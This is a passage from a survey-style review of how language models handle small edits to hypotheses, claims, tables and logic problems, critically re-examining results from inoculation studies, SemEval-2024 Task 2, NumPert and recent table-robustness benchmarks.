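The rise on alpha-1 after training on misspellings may not be a real improvement. The paper formally describes the edited examples as coming from the training set, but the edits by Shankarampeta and colleagues come from the development set and alpha-1. RoBERTa's 67.10% on paraphrases also suggests that these weren't training hypotheses, because it scored 92.98% on training hypotheses after label-preserving edits in the experiments by Gupta, Bhat and colleagues. If half of the 500 misspelled hypotheses came from alpha-1, the model was trained on slightly misspelled versions of 250 test items with their correct labels. Learning those alone could raise its alpha-1 score by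 almost 4 points, more than the measured 2.6.

### Did the model learn about numbers?

The results for numbers and locations may have a simpler explanation than better reasoning. Neither set contains any entailments, so a model could learn from 500 such examples to stop answering "entailment" without learning anything about numbers or places. It would then only have to tell neutral hypotheses from contradictions, which it could often do without comparing any value with the table.

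This would explain why the two kinds of training are almost interchangeable, and why both hurt performance so much on sets that contain entailments. It also fits the human check by Shankarampeta and colleagues, in which the evaluator accepted only about 80% of the number and location labels, so a reader who judged every hypothesis correctly would score about 80%. The trained models scored 85.4% and 86.1%, so they may have learned the rule, including the cases where it gives the wrong label. But the samples were small, and Gupta, Pandya and colleagues adjusted some of the edits by hand.

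For the number set, even always answering contradiction might score this well, since neutral hypotheses with numbers seem to be rare.

The explanation probably fails for the number-trained model, though, if it means that the model never answers entailment. A model that never gives that answer can score at most 67% on alpha-1, where a third of the pairs are entailments. To match the number-trained model's 62.06%, it would have to label 93% of the contradictions and neutral pairs correctly, far more than RoBERTa usually manages, so the number-trained model must still answer entailment fairly often. The location-trained model would need 84%, which is more plausible, so it may have nearly stopped giving that answer.

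Two further experiments by Gupta, Pandya and colleagues help to separate the effects. They trained RoBERTa on mixtures of only some kinds of edit, with up to 500 examples of each:

| Mixture | Alpha-1 | Numbers | Locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, numbers and locations (500 each) | 58.0% | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| Misspellings and numbers (500 each) | 70.9% | 84.1% | 77.7% |

Misspelled hypotheses keep their original labels, so they include ordinary entailments. Adding them to the number edits preserved most of the alpha-1 score, which supports the idea that missing entailments caused the loss. In the other mixture, the only entailments are negated sentences, and the alpha-1 score fell about as far as it did after training on locations. But the number score stayed at 84.1% even when the model still predicted entailment for ordinary hypotheses, so the model must be distinguishing those from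 hypotheses with edited numbers. It may compare the numbers with the table, or it may only detect implausible values, such as the year 3147.

The most direct evidence would be the share of entailment answers on alpha-1 before and after training, but the paper graphs the model's answers by label only for the edited sets. Training on 500 unedited contradiction and neutral pairs would also be a useful control. If scores on number and location edits rose just as much, the edits themselves would have contributed nothing.

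Researchers could check whether the model compares numbers with the table by testing it on both the original and edited versions of each hypothesis. A model that makes the comparison should answer entailment for "released in 1979" and contradiction for "released in 1978". A model that has learned to associate numbers with contradiction would answer contradiction for both. The new numbers should also be plausible, so that the model can't recognize them without the table.

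### One edit after another, or all together

A developer usually wants one model that can handle every kind of edit. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues first trained RoBERTa on all five sets in sequence, in four different orders. The final model mostly resembled one trained only on the last set:

| Last set in the sequence | Alpha-1 after the sequence | Alpha-1 after training on that set alone |
|---|---|---|
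| Misspellings | 74.67% | 75.28% |
| Paraphrases | 73.44% | 73.56% |
| Numbers | 61.67% | 62.06% |
| Locations | 55.00% | 55.78% |

This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases the effects of earlier training. After fine-tuning on a sequence that began with number edits and ended with misspellings, the model scored 56.1% on number edits, 11 points below its starting score.

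Mixing the examples worked better. With 500 of each kind in random order, accuracy on the edited sets rose by 8.5 points on average, and the alpha-1 score hardly changed:

| Test set | Before | After mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 46.90% | 66.06% |
| Numbers | 67.20% | 82.02% |
| Locations | 70.20% | 80.52% |
| Misspellings | 57.30% | 56.98% |
| Paraphrases | 67.10% | 65.64% |
| Alpha-1 | 72.72% | 72.62% |
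| Alpha-2 | 64.83% | 64.34% |
| Alpha-3 | 62.33% | 59.20% |

The whole gain comes from negation, numbers and locations, the three edits that change labels. The score on alpha-3, which has unfamiliar kinds of table, fell by 3 points. The alpha-1 score may be somewhat too high if the training examples included edited hypotheses from that set.

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues also tried giving the model more examples of the edits it found hardest. With 1,500 examples in total, this raised the average gain from 7.0 to 7.9 points, but with 500 it did slightly worse than an even mixture.

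To test the model on an unfamiliar edit, they swapped words in about 100 hypotheses, as in "Josh Groban was inside born of the U.S." They write that mixed training with more examples made the model more robust to this edit, but it scored 79% before any inoculation and between 71.6% and 74.6% afterwards. Although 100 items are too few to establish that accuracy fell, the scores are no evidence that the training helped with edits it didn't include.

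They also fine-tuned three generative language models on 50 examples of each type of edit and 50 unedited ones, balanced across the three labels. Average accuracy on the edited sets rose for GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and for Mistral 7B, a small open model. It did not rise for Flan-T5-Large, which is even smaller and had already been trained on NLI.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues conclude that inoculation doesn't overcome the model's problems, while Gupta, Pandya and colleagues recommend mixed training to make models robust. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues found that training on negation, numbers or locations alone lowered the alpha-1 score by 6 to 17 points, similar to the 7-point loss in the earlier study. The loss disappeared only when the mixture also contained misspelled and paraphrased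 hypotheses, which keep their original labels and so help the model retain its performance on the ordinary task.

The number of examples is less likely to explain the difference. Mixed training with only 100 examples of each edit already gained 5.8 points and kept the alpha-1 score at 70.40%, while Gupta, Bhat and colleagues gained no more from 300 edited hypotheses than from 100.

The studies also define success differently. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues want a model to do well on both the ordinary and the edited test sets. The average gain of 8.5 points covers only the edited sets, so a loss on alpha-3 doesn't reduce it. The edits in the earlier study are also harder to exploit because they include contradictions turned into entailments, so a model can't improve simply by avoiding entailment.

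### What a gain says about the original failure

If a model improves after training on a few hundred edited examples, its original training data probably lacked something they supply, but that may be only a shortcut that works on the edited set. The results on number edits don't rule this out. Negation is a better test because it swaps entailment and contradiction, so giving the same answer every time doesn't work. The number-trained model's low score on negation also suggests that the negation set contains entailments. Mixed training raised the negation score by 19 points without lowering the alpha-1 score, so much of the original failure probably came from the scarcity of simple negations in the training data.

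Even the gain on negation might not require the table. The model could use artifacts to guess the label of the sentence without "not" and then reverse its guess. A hypothesis-only model gets about 60% of alpha-1 right, so this strategy could account for much of the 66% accuracy on negated hypotheses. Training a hypothesis-only model on the same mixture would show how much of that accuracy is possible without the table.

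A failure to improve can also have more than one explanation. The misspelling score barely changed after 500 examples, and faulty labels are unlikely to be the reason. By Liu and colleagues' reasoning, this suggests a weakness in RoBERTa. That weakness depends on how badly the words are damaged, since RoBERTa did well with a single misspelled word on MultiNLI. However, 500 examples may be too few for it to learn to read several misspelled words in one short sentence.

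## Large language models tested on edited hypotheses and claims

A large language model can do NLI without fine-tuning, using a prompt that describes the task, supplies a premise and a hypothesis, and asks for one of the labels. A model prompted this way has less opportunity than a fine-tuned RoBERTa to learn the artifacts of one dataset. If artifacts were the only problem, prompted models should lose little accuracy when someone edits the hypothesis.

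### Prompting in 2023

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on edited examples and also prompted several large language models with the same five kinds of edit. For each kind, they tested the models on 300 edited hypotheses and the unedited versions. The main models, all long superseded, were GPT-3.5, Meta's LLaMA-2-70b and Google's Flan-T5-XXL, the last of which had already been trained on NLI data. With a prompt that only explained the task, GPT-3.5 averaged 69.45% on the originals and 57.59% on the edited versions. LLaMA-2-70b fell from 62.84% to 53.30%, and Flan-T5-XXL from 73.98% to 66.06%.

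These averages mix oversensitivity with undersensitivity. The table groups the kinds of edit by whether they keep every label or flip some, and averages their scores within each group.

| Model and prompt | Misspellings and paraphrases: before | After | Negations, numbers and locations: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, task only | 69.0% | 55.7% | 69.8% | 58.9% |
| GPT-3.5, solved examples | 71.8% | 65.5% | 72.4% | 63.3% |
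| LLaMA-2-70b, task only | 59.5% | 54.2% | 65.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-2-70b, solved examples | 69.1% | 64.5% | 72.0% | 61.4% |
| Flan-T5-XXL, task only | 74.8% | 66.2% | 73.4% | 66.0% |

With the simple prompt, GPT-3.5 lost slightly more accuracy on edits that keep the label than on edits that change it, and its largest loss was 17 points on misspellings. LLaMA-2-70b lost more than twice as much on edits that change the label as on edits that keep it. Some of the loss on numbers and locations comes from wrong labels in those sets. With this prompt, all three models scored lower on those sets than the roughly 67% they would get by always giving the same answer.

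The solved examples came from unedited data and included written-out reasoning. They narrowed GPT-3.5's average gap from 11.9 to 8.0 points and LLaMA-2-70b's from 9.5 to 8.2. GPT-3.5 improved most on negation, from 53.0% to 69.6%, but its score on edited numbers fell from 62.7% to 59.3%. With 300 items per set, a change of three points could be due to chance.

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues also wrote prompts that warned the model about one kind of edit and included solved examples of it. For typing errors, they told the model to correct misspelled words but leave unexpected numbers alone, because a different number may change the question. With this warning, GPT-3.5 averaged 67.1% on the edited sets and 68.05% on the originals, a gap of less than 1 point. Compared with the plain solved examples, the edited score was 3 points higher and the original score 4 points lower, so the gap narrowed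 mostly because the model did worse on unedited hypotheses.

The warning didn't work for LLaMA-2-70b, which scored 69% on the originals and 53% on their misspelled versions. The gap was 16 points, compared with 5 under the simplest prompt. GPT-3.5 had lower average scores on edited hypotheses with the other four warnings than with solved examples alone. Some of the instructions were poor. The one about locations was to check maps, atlases and official websites, although the model had only the prompt, and the one about negation described "I don't need no help" as a triple negation.

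### Separate scores for changing and keeping an answer

SemEval is an annual series of competitions in which research teams test language systems on shared data. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 2*, describe one of these competitions, which uses reports of breast cancer trials. The premise is a section of one report, or of two reports to be compared, and the hypothesis is a statement written by an expert. The label is either entailment or contradiction.

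For each of the 500 test statements, the organizers made three paraphrases, three rewritten statements meant to contradict the original, and three versions with a medical definition added. They also edited the numbers in statements that had suitable ones. For example, they changed "lasts a total of 14 days" to "lasts 2 weeks", which keeps the label, and to "lasts a total of 3 hours", which flips it. ChatGPT wrote all the edits except the added definitions, and people corrected its output. The set has 5,000 edited statements.

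Jullien and colleagues scored the two kinds of edit separately. The system's answer, *f*, is 1 for entailment and 0 for contradiction. As before, *x* is the original, *x*′ is the edited version and *O* is the correct label.

- Faithfulness is the average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| over edits with *O*(*x*′) ≠ *O*(*x*), counting only originals that the system got right.
- Consistency is the average of 1 − |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| over edits with *O*(*x*′) = *O*(*x*), whether or not the system got the original right.

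Faithfulness is therefore one minus the rate of undersensitivity. With only two labels, a changed answer is necessarily the correct one, and random guessing gives 0.5 on both scores.

Twenty-five teams described their systems in papers. The selection below includes the best score in each column, with F1 measured on the unedited statements:

| Team and model | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
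| Edinburgh Clinical NLP: GPT-4, prompting only | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| NYCU-NLP: SOLAR 10.7B, fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| FZI-WIM: Mixtral-8x7B, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| YNU-HPCC: DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Concordia University: BART, fine-tuned | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

GPT-4 and DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, scored almost the same on the unedited statements, but DeBERTa wrongly kept its answer after a third of the label-flipping edits and GPT-4 after only a twentieth. The BART system changed its answer mostly when it shouldn't have. It may have answered entailment to nearly every edited statement, which would explain both of its low scores. Systems with high faithfulness also tended to have high consistency, with a rank correlation of 0.71.

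Across all 25 systems, faithfulness averaged 0.72 and consistency 0.67. The difference may mean that the systems were worse at keeping an answer than at changing one, or it may come from the scoring. Consistency includes the originals that a system got wrong, which faithfulness leaves out, and a system is probably less confident in its answers to those and more likely to change them.

The added definitions are another difficulty because a trial report doesn't entail a definition of, for example, "lacks energy", whereas the phrase "and true is true" in the earlier stress tests follows from any premise. Jullien and colleagues treat the definitions as established truths that leave the label unchanged, so a system that requires the report to support the whole statement would reject an edited entailment and score lower on consistency.

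Some labels may also be wrong. Jullien and colleagues label every statement rewritten to contradict the original as a contradiction, because it disagrees with the original. This label is guaranteed to be correct only if the original is true. If a trial lasted 14 days and the original statement was "The trial lasted 21 days", then "The trial did not last 21 days" contradicts the original but is an entailment. If the reviewers missed such an error, a system that correctly changed its answer would score lower on consistency.

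Liu and Thoma (2024), in *FZI-WIM at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, found that asking their model to reason step by step improved faithfulness considerably over asking for the label alone. Taking a majority vote over several such attempts added less than a point to either faithfulness or consistency. Micluța-Câmpeanu, Creangă and colleagues (2024), in *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, prompted SOLAR without fine-tuning it and reached a consistency of 0.72. Their error analysis showed that the model relied on shortcuts, especially when an edit preserved the meaning.

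The organizers kept the details of the edits secret until the test phase ended, but several teams guessed the general approach and trained on their own edits. Systems trained on additional data, including such edits and ordinary NLI datasets, scored an average of 0.13 higher on faithfulness. Jullien and colleagues caution that training aimed at particular edits may not help with new ones.

### Edited numbers in fact-checking

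Fact-checking resembles NLI, with the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, edited the numbers in claims that fact-checkers had published, leaving the evidence unchanged. They used only claims labelled true or false. These are the six types of edit:

| Type of edit | Original | Claim stays true | Claim becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in words | 12 | twelve | fifteen |
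| Approximation | 1,025 dollars | about 1000 dollars | about 1200 dollars |
| Range | 25 percent | between 20 and 30 percent | between 30 and 40 percent |
| Random number | 100,000 | | 423,823 |
| Masking | 100,000 | | ###### |
| Minus sign | 4% | | -4% |

Aarnes and Setty edited false claims only in ways that kept them false, because a claim can be false for several reasons and correcting the number may not make it true. They checked all the edits by hand.

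The next table shows the accuracy of four of the models on claims that were true before the edit. None of the four received examples in the prompt, and Gemini ran without its reasoning mode.

| Edit | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3-70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.15% | 82.69% | 87.32% | 85.38% |
| Number in words, now false | 86.38% | 83.57% | 68.54% | 56.81% |
| Approximation, now false | 93.53% | 95.29% | 87.65% | 68.24% |
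| Range, now false | 92.02% | 93.09% | 82.45% | 75.00% |
| Random number, now false | 89.20% | 96.71% | 91.08% | 78.87% |
| Minus sign, now false | 33.33% | 54.90% | 62.75% | 25.49% |
| Masking, now false | 19.72% | 25.82% | 10.80% | 11.27% |
| Number in words, still true | 77.00% | 79.81% | 86.38% | 92.96% |
| Approximation, still true | 75.29% | 60.69% | 71.76% | 81.18% |
| Range, still true | 73.40% | 43.92% | 70.21% | 79.79% |

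In every model tested with this prompt, masking the number lowered accuracy by 54 to 77 points, and adding a minus sign lowered it by 13 to 60. Aarnes and Setty conclude that even leading models are highly vulnerable to numerical edits. But these two edits, which produced the lowest scores, also have the most questionable labels. A claim with its number masked no longer states an amount, so "neutral" would often fit better than "false". The models usually treated the masking symbols as a placeholder and filled in the number from the evidence. They often read the minus sign as a misplaced hyphen, as a human reader might. Only 51 claims had an added minus sign, so those scores are also imprecise.

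On the other four edits that make a claim false, GPT-5 and Gemini were right 84% to 97% of the time. If GPT-5 had ignored these edits, it could have been right only on the claims it had wrongly rejected before the edit, about 24% of them, so it detected most of the changes. Some of its remaining errors may reflect a reasonable tolerance for small numerical differences. When the program rewrote numbers in words, it also made the value 10% larger, and in one of the study's examples a model treated $330,000 as a minor discrepancy from $300,000.

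The bottom rows show that models can also reject true claims. Gemini rejected most of the claims that gave a correct range, although it was excellent at rejecting incorrect ones. It apparently tended to answer "false" whenever the claim gave a range and the evidence gave an exact figure. GPT-5 accepted true claims with ranges almost as often as it accepted the unedited claims. GPT-4o mini was the weakest of the four on claims that had become false but the best on claims that stayed true, so ranking models by only one kind of edit would be misleading.

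Aarnes and Setty also tried a prompt with one false example of each type of edit, on Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without reasoning, Qwen's accuracy rose from 16% to 68% on masked numbers and from 43% to 76% on minus signs. Gemini with reasoning rose from 59% to 88% on minus signs, but only from 17% to 26% on masked numbers. All the edited examples in the prompt were false, and the models became more inclined to answer "false", even for true claims. Gemini with reasoning accepted 63% of the unedited true claims, down from 72%, and Qwen with reasoning 71%, down from 86%.

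The models' reasoning was longer when their answers were wrong. Gemini averaged 877 tokens (words or parts of words) for wrong answers and 635 for right ones, and Qwen averaged 876 and 397. Aarnes and Setty attribute some errors to "overthinking", and one of their examples fits this description. But difficult claims also require more reasoning and cause more errors, so the averages don't show that shorter reasoning would help.

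### Training on edited numbers

In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026), the same researchers tested whether training on such edits makes a model more reliable. They fine-tuned small Qwen3 models on equal numbers of original and edited claims, using the same six types of edit. The main method, QLoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They compared these models with GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they did not fine-tune. The first three columns are for claims that were true before any edit.

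| Model | True, unedited | Edited, still true | Edited, now false | False, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 78.12% | 80.28% | 73.96% | 95.33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.71% | 73.56% | 73.91% | 91.48% |
| Qwen3-8B, not fine-tuned | 86.35% | 84.92% | 62.80% | 94.30% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on originals | 95.83% | 95.78% | 8.65% | 96.75% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on both | 93.18% | 91.38% | 97.67% | 97.40% |
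| Qwen3-8B, trained on edits | 94.70% | 94.49% | 98.74% | 95.45% |

Training on the original claims alone made the model better at recognizing true claims, but it then accepted more than 90% of them after an edit had made them false. Because nothing in its training had required it to compare the numbers, it had probably learned to recognize the wording and topics of true claims, or signs of agreement elsewhere in the evidence, which remain when a number is changed.

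Adding edited claims to the training data solved this problem but slightly reduced accuracy on true claims. Compared with training on the original claims alone, accuracy fell by 2.65 points on unedited true claims and by 4.4 points on edited claims that were still true. Every score was higher than before fine-tuning.

Most of the 24-point lead in the table that the Qwen model trained on both kinds of claim has over GPT-5.4 Pro comes from two edits. GPT-5.4 Pro scored only 17% on masked numbers and 39% on minus signs. On the other four edits, it averaged about 90%, weighted by the number of claims, compared with 97% for the Qwen model. The Qwen model had also learned in fine-tuning that a masked claim counts as false, a convention that other models have no reason to assume. When Aarnes and Setty left masking out of the training data, the score on masked claims was only 13%.

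Training on some kinds of edits only partly carried over to others. A model that wasn't trained on approximations still rejected 98% of the false ones, but it accepted only 54% of the true ones. A model trained only on random numbers rejected 94% of the false ranges and accepted 18% of the true ones. To learn which edits change the right answer, a model seems to need training examples of edits that leave it the same.

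Aarnes and Setty also checked whether the models were just recognizing unusual numbers, in which case training should help most with large, conspicuous changes. Training added 7.5 points when the new value was within 10% of the old one, but only 2.9 when the difference was more than 100%. This is good evidence that the models compared quantities, although it doesn't show that they learned every kind of comparison a claim might require.

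VitaminC, a different dataset, pairs an unchanged claim with two versions of a Wikipedia sentence, from before and after a revision. When the versions differed only in a number, the model trained on edited claims labelled both correctly for 54.45% of the pairs, down from 84.25% before fine-tuning. It labelled "$24.9 million" as support for "grossed more than $25 million". Its training had rewarded checking whether two numbers were about equal, but this claim requires deciding which is larger.

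Training on both datasets fixed this. The model was then right about both versions in 97.15% of the VitaminC pairs and scored 98.20% on the original and edited fact-checking claims combined. The model could learn both tasks, so its earlier failure on VitaminC came from the choice of training examples.

### Recent scores on tables

Published results for 2026 on the unedited table datasets come mostly from smaller open models. *InterTab* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave models pictures of tables instead of text. Qwen3-VL-8B reached 72.19% on InfoTabS and 82.25% on TabFact, a dataset of true and false claims about Wikipedia tables. The paper's own model, trained to zoom in on the relevant cells, reached 73.59% and 87.95%. The InfoTabS scores are close to the 74.88% that RoBERTa-large reached in 2020, although the input format differs and the test pairs may too. People matched the gold label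 only about 80% of the time on InfoTabS, so there is little room for improvement on that dataset.

How a model is prompted can matter more than its size. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B scored 64.1% on the harder of TabFact's two test sets when it answered directly and 84.5% when it reasoned first. The smaller Qwen3-8B scored 77.6% with reasoning, which was higher than the larger model's score when answering directly. Fine-tuning also helps. *CoReTab* (2026) reports gains of 12.91 points on TabFact and 5.83 on InfoTabS from training a model to reason about tables with program code.

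None of these scores is for edited hypotheses. Nobody appears to have published results for the leading models of 2026 on alpha-2 or on the fourteen sets generated by rule, and we can't infer how current models would do from the scores of RoBERTa, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 on those sets. The closest recent evidence is GPT-5.4 Pro's performance on edited claims, where the premises are articles and most edits change numbers.

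### Contamination

Another problem with testing current models on the old sets is contamination, which means that a model may have seen the test items and their labels during training. InfoTabS has been public since 2020 and its edited versions since 2022. Contamination usually makes scores too high, but with edited test sets it can also make a model look worse than it is.

Suppose a model that relies on the table gets 80% of the hypotheses right, both before and after a label-flipping edit. Now suppose it has also memorized the labels of a fifth of the originals and repeats those labels after the edit. Its score on the originals rises to 84% (20% from memory and 80% of the rest), while its score on the edited versions falls to 64%. The 20-point gap would look like a general inability to notice edits, although it comes entirely from the memorized items. If the model had memorized the edited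 versions too, it would score 84% on both, and the gap would disappear even though the model was no better at reading tables.

GPT-3.5 may have seen InfoTabS in training but not the edited sets, because its training data ran to 2021, after InfoTabS was released but before the edited sets were. Contamination could therefore have raised its scores only on the original set, but nobody has measured by how much.

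Fact-checking claims carry a similar risk because their verdicts are on public websites. A model trained on a claim and its "true" verdict may still label the claim true after someone changes the number. Aarnes and Setty acknowledge in *NumPert* that leaked test data could have affected their results. In their later study, they kept each claim and its edited versions in the same data split, so that the fine-tuned models couldn't be trained on one version and tested on another. This doesn't address any claims already in Qwen3's pre-training data.

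Developers also deliberately train models on these datasets. Li and colleagues built 21,721 worked solutions from eight table datasets, including InfoTabS and TabFact, and plan to release them. Training on the official training examples is legitimate, but a large model trained this way can learn the crowd workers' habits, just as RoBERTa could. Its scores aren't directly comparable with those of a model that has never seen the dataset.

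Generating new edits from the old hypotheses would only partly solve the problem, because the model may have memorized the originals. A safer test would use newly written hypotheses and edits, based on tables about events that happened after the model's training data ends. Researchers could also have the model label old and new hypotheses without the tables. If similar writers produced both sets, artifacts should raise both scores about equally, so a much higher score on the old set would suggest memorized labels or facts.

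## Large language models tested on edited tables, questions and program specifications

Most recent tests of small edits leave the hypothesis unchanged and edit something else, such as the table that a question is about, the rules of a logic problem or the description of a program. Many use open questions instead of the three NLI labels, so an edit can keep the correct answer, change it or remove it. If the edit removes the answer, the model should say that the question can't be answered, much as the correct NLI label becomes neutral when the decisive row is missing.

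*RobuT* (2023) was the forerunner for tables. Human experts made ten types of edits to table headers, table contents, questions or a mix of these. It contains 143,477 pairs of original and edited examples from three sets of questions about tables. Its edits to rows and columns don't change the table's meaning, so they test for oversensitivity.

### Damaged tables that keep their answer

In *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, Dutta, Nigam and colleagues (2026) imitated the damage that occurs when people scan, convert or copy tables. Some edits damage the values, for example by turning 57 into "S7" or swapping commas and decimal points. Others damage the layout by shifting a column down, shifting a row sideways, or merging or splitting rows. A program generated 3,891 damaged tables. A language model and then five people removed tables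 whose meaning was lost and tables where the damage didn't affect how to work out the answer. This left 506 tables, each with its original question and answer.

The table shows the models' accuracy when they received the input table as text and could run code. In the "warned" columns, the prompt also told them to look out for such damage.

| Model | Intact tables | Damaged values | Damaged values, warned | Damaged layout | Damaged layout, warned |
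|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.99% | 69.71% | 82.16% | 60.75% | 66.79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.55% | 84.23% | 90.46% | 73.96% | 78.93% |

Across all input formats, the two models averaged 68% on damaged tables without a warning, about 16 points less than on intact ones. The warning recovered most of the loss from damaged values but less of the loss from damaged layouts. Even with the warning, Opus answered only 57% of the questions correctly when a column had moved down, although it got every question right when rows had moved sideways. A sideways shift is easy to notice because it puts names under headings for numbers, whereas a column that has moved down still contains the right kind of value in every row.

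Dutta and colleagues don't compare these results with warned models' scores on intact tables, which the models might wrongly "repair".

When a column of dates slips down a row, each record gets a false date. The correct answer stays the same only if the reader treats the shift as damage and rejects the false dates. Tests with counterfactual tables use the opposite convention, in which the model is supposed to accept the false values. A model has to infer from the pattern of changes which convention applies, and it can guess wrong even if it read the table correctly.

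Dutta and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models to check tables for damage before answering. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy rose from 30% to 39% on damaged tables and from 33% to 56% on intact ones, so the training probably helped mainly with answering questions about tables in general.

### Finding an error and deciding what to do about it

*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on Qwen Plus, MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-5 Mini that separate noticing damage in a table from the next step in the task. The tables contained missing values, implausible values, outliers, inconsistent formats or contradictions between cells.

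In the first experiment, the models had to list the rows with errors that could affect the answer. The researchers changed only the order of the rows, without changing the errors or the answer. Without running code, the models found all the relevant rows in 44% to 61% of cases when those rows were near the top of the table, and in 59% to 73% when they were near the bottom. Spreading the faulty rows further apart lowered the rate by 8 to 16 percentage points. The models were therefore oversensitive to row order.

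The second experiment compared the models' accuracy on three versions of each of 154 tables: the faulty original, a copy with every relevant error marked, and a copy that people had repaired. Marking the errors made little difference. When the models could execute code, they scored 39 to 59 points higher on the repaired tables than on the marked ones.

People can also reasonably disagree about how to repair a table. The reviewers corrected a value if the rest of the table allowed it and otherwise dropped the row. A model that drops a row where the reviewers corrected a value will usually calculate a different total and be marked wrong. Some of the gap may therefore arise because the models didn't know the reviewers' rules. In a further test, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen Plus a list of suspected errors, and it scored 6.4 points higher with detailed instructions for handling errors than with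 general guidance.

### Tables that no longer contain the answer

*TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests seven types of edit that make a question unanswerable and twelve that leave its answer unchanged. The first group either deletes something necessary, such as a column or a file, or creates a conflict, such as two values for the same fact or one heading for two different columns. The second group reorders or reshapes the table, converts units, renames headings or adds irrelevant data. Language models produced the edits, and ten experts checked them. The final set has 1,205 items without an answer and 1,135 whose answer is unchanged.

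Eight models worked on the files with program code. When an edit removed the answer, a model earned a full point for declining to answer or asking for clarification, if it gave the correct reason, and half a point for noticing the problem but answering anyway. When the edit kept the answer, the failure rate covers only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit.

| Model | Refusal score, answer removed (higher is better) | Failure rate, answer kept (lower is better) |
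|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.21% | 13.23% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 14.92% | 11.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.58% | 9.10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.16% | 13.17% |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.10% | 10.56% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.50% | 36.99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.98% | 12.04% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6.04% | 16.79% |

Most models handled edits that kept the answer fairly well, but even GPT-5.5 failed to validly refuse about two thirds of the unanswerable questions. The eight models show no sign of the trade-off between invariance and sensitivity that Tramèr and colleagues found in image classifiers. If anything, the models that refused more often were slightly more stable under edits that kept the answer.

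The average refusal score was 16.49% after deletions and 0.46% after conflicts. Shi and colleagues suggest that models follow any calculation that runs and don't check whether the data support it. A program will usually stop with an error if a column it needs is missing, but if two columns have the same heading, it can use either one and return a normal-looking number.

These models failed in a similar way to RoBERTa on InfoTabS, where it usually gave the same answer after the relevant rows were removed. However, RoBERTa had neutral as one of its three possible answers, while these models had to refuse without being told that they could. Prompts that mentioned possible problems with the data raised the scores substantially, especially for stronger models, but the scores remained low.

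The right response to missing data is also partly a matter of convention. Suppose a question asks for the average length of ten albums and one length is missing. Under the rules that Zhang and colleagues use, the model should drop that row and average the other nine. In *TrustDABench*, deleting a necessary value is meant to make the question unanswerable, so a careful analyst who gave the average of nine and mentioned the gap would earn half a point at most.

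The failure rates for harmless edits include some errors that the edits didn't cause, because a model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong the next time. This instability would affect all the edits about equally, so it wouldn't explain why their effects differed widely. Shuffling rows or columns did little harm. The most damaging edit for every model was adding rows marked as not being observations, which the models included in their calculations.

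### Logic problems with changed operators

Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, found a way to assign new gold labels that avoids both fixed rules and human judgement. It has four steps:

1. Translate a logic problem into symbols.
2. Change one operator, for example from "or" to "and", or from "less than" to "greater than".
3. Have a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements, calculate the answer to the whole edited problem.
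4. Have a language model rewrite the original sentence to match the new symbols.

The solver uses all the premises, so it can detect when another premise keeps the old answer true. The translations are the weak point, although people who checked a sample found few errors.

For the edits that keep the answer, Thatikonda and colleagues report a flip rate, the share of problems on which the model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right:

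flip rate = (right to wrong + wrong to right) / all edited problems.

These results are for FOLIO, a dataset in which the model judges whether a conclusion follows from several premises. All the models reasoned step by step.

| Model | Flip rate, one edit, same answer | Change in accuracy, same answer | Change in accuracy, new answer | Old answer given after it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 41.18% | −5.59 points | −27.33 points | 36.23% |
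| Gemma3-27B | 16.18% | +3.55 points | −23.33 points | 27.54% |
| Llama3-8B | 23.53% | +5.29 points | −21.33 points | 42.03% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 29.41% | −0.47 points | −4.67 points | 23.19% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.29% | −0.12 points | −22.67 points | 15.94% |

Edits that kept the right answer barely changed average accuracy, because gains on some problems cancelled losses on others. Unlike typing errors, these edits change the meaning of the problem, so a model that changes its answer isn't simply being oversensitive. If "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" becomes "to the left", the answer to a question about a third book may stay the same, but the model still has to work out a different arrangement. If a model's answers vary from one run to the next, some of the changes would also have occurred without any edit.

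The drop in accuracy when the answer changes is stronger evidence of undersensitivity, because similar edits that kept the answer serve as a control. FOLIO is public, so the models may have learned some of the original answers. But repeating old answers can't explain all of Qwen's loss, since its accuracy fell by nearly 23 points and it gave the old answer in only 16% of cases. The percentages in the last column are based on only 69 edited problems.

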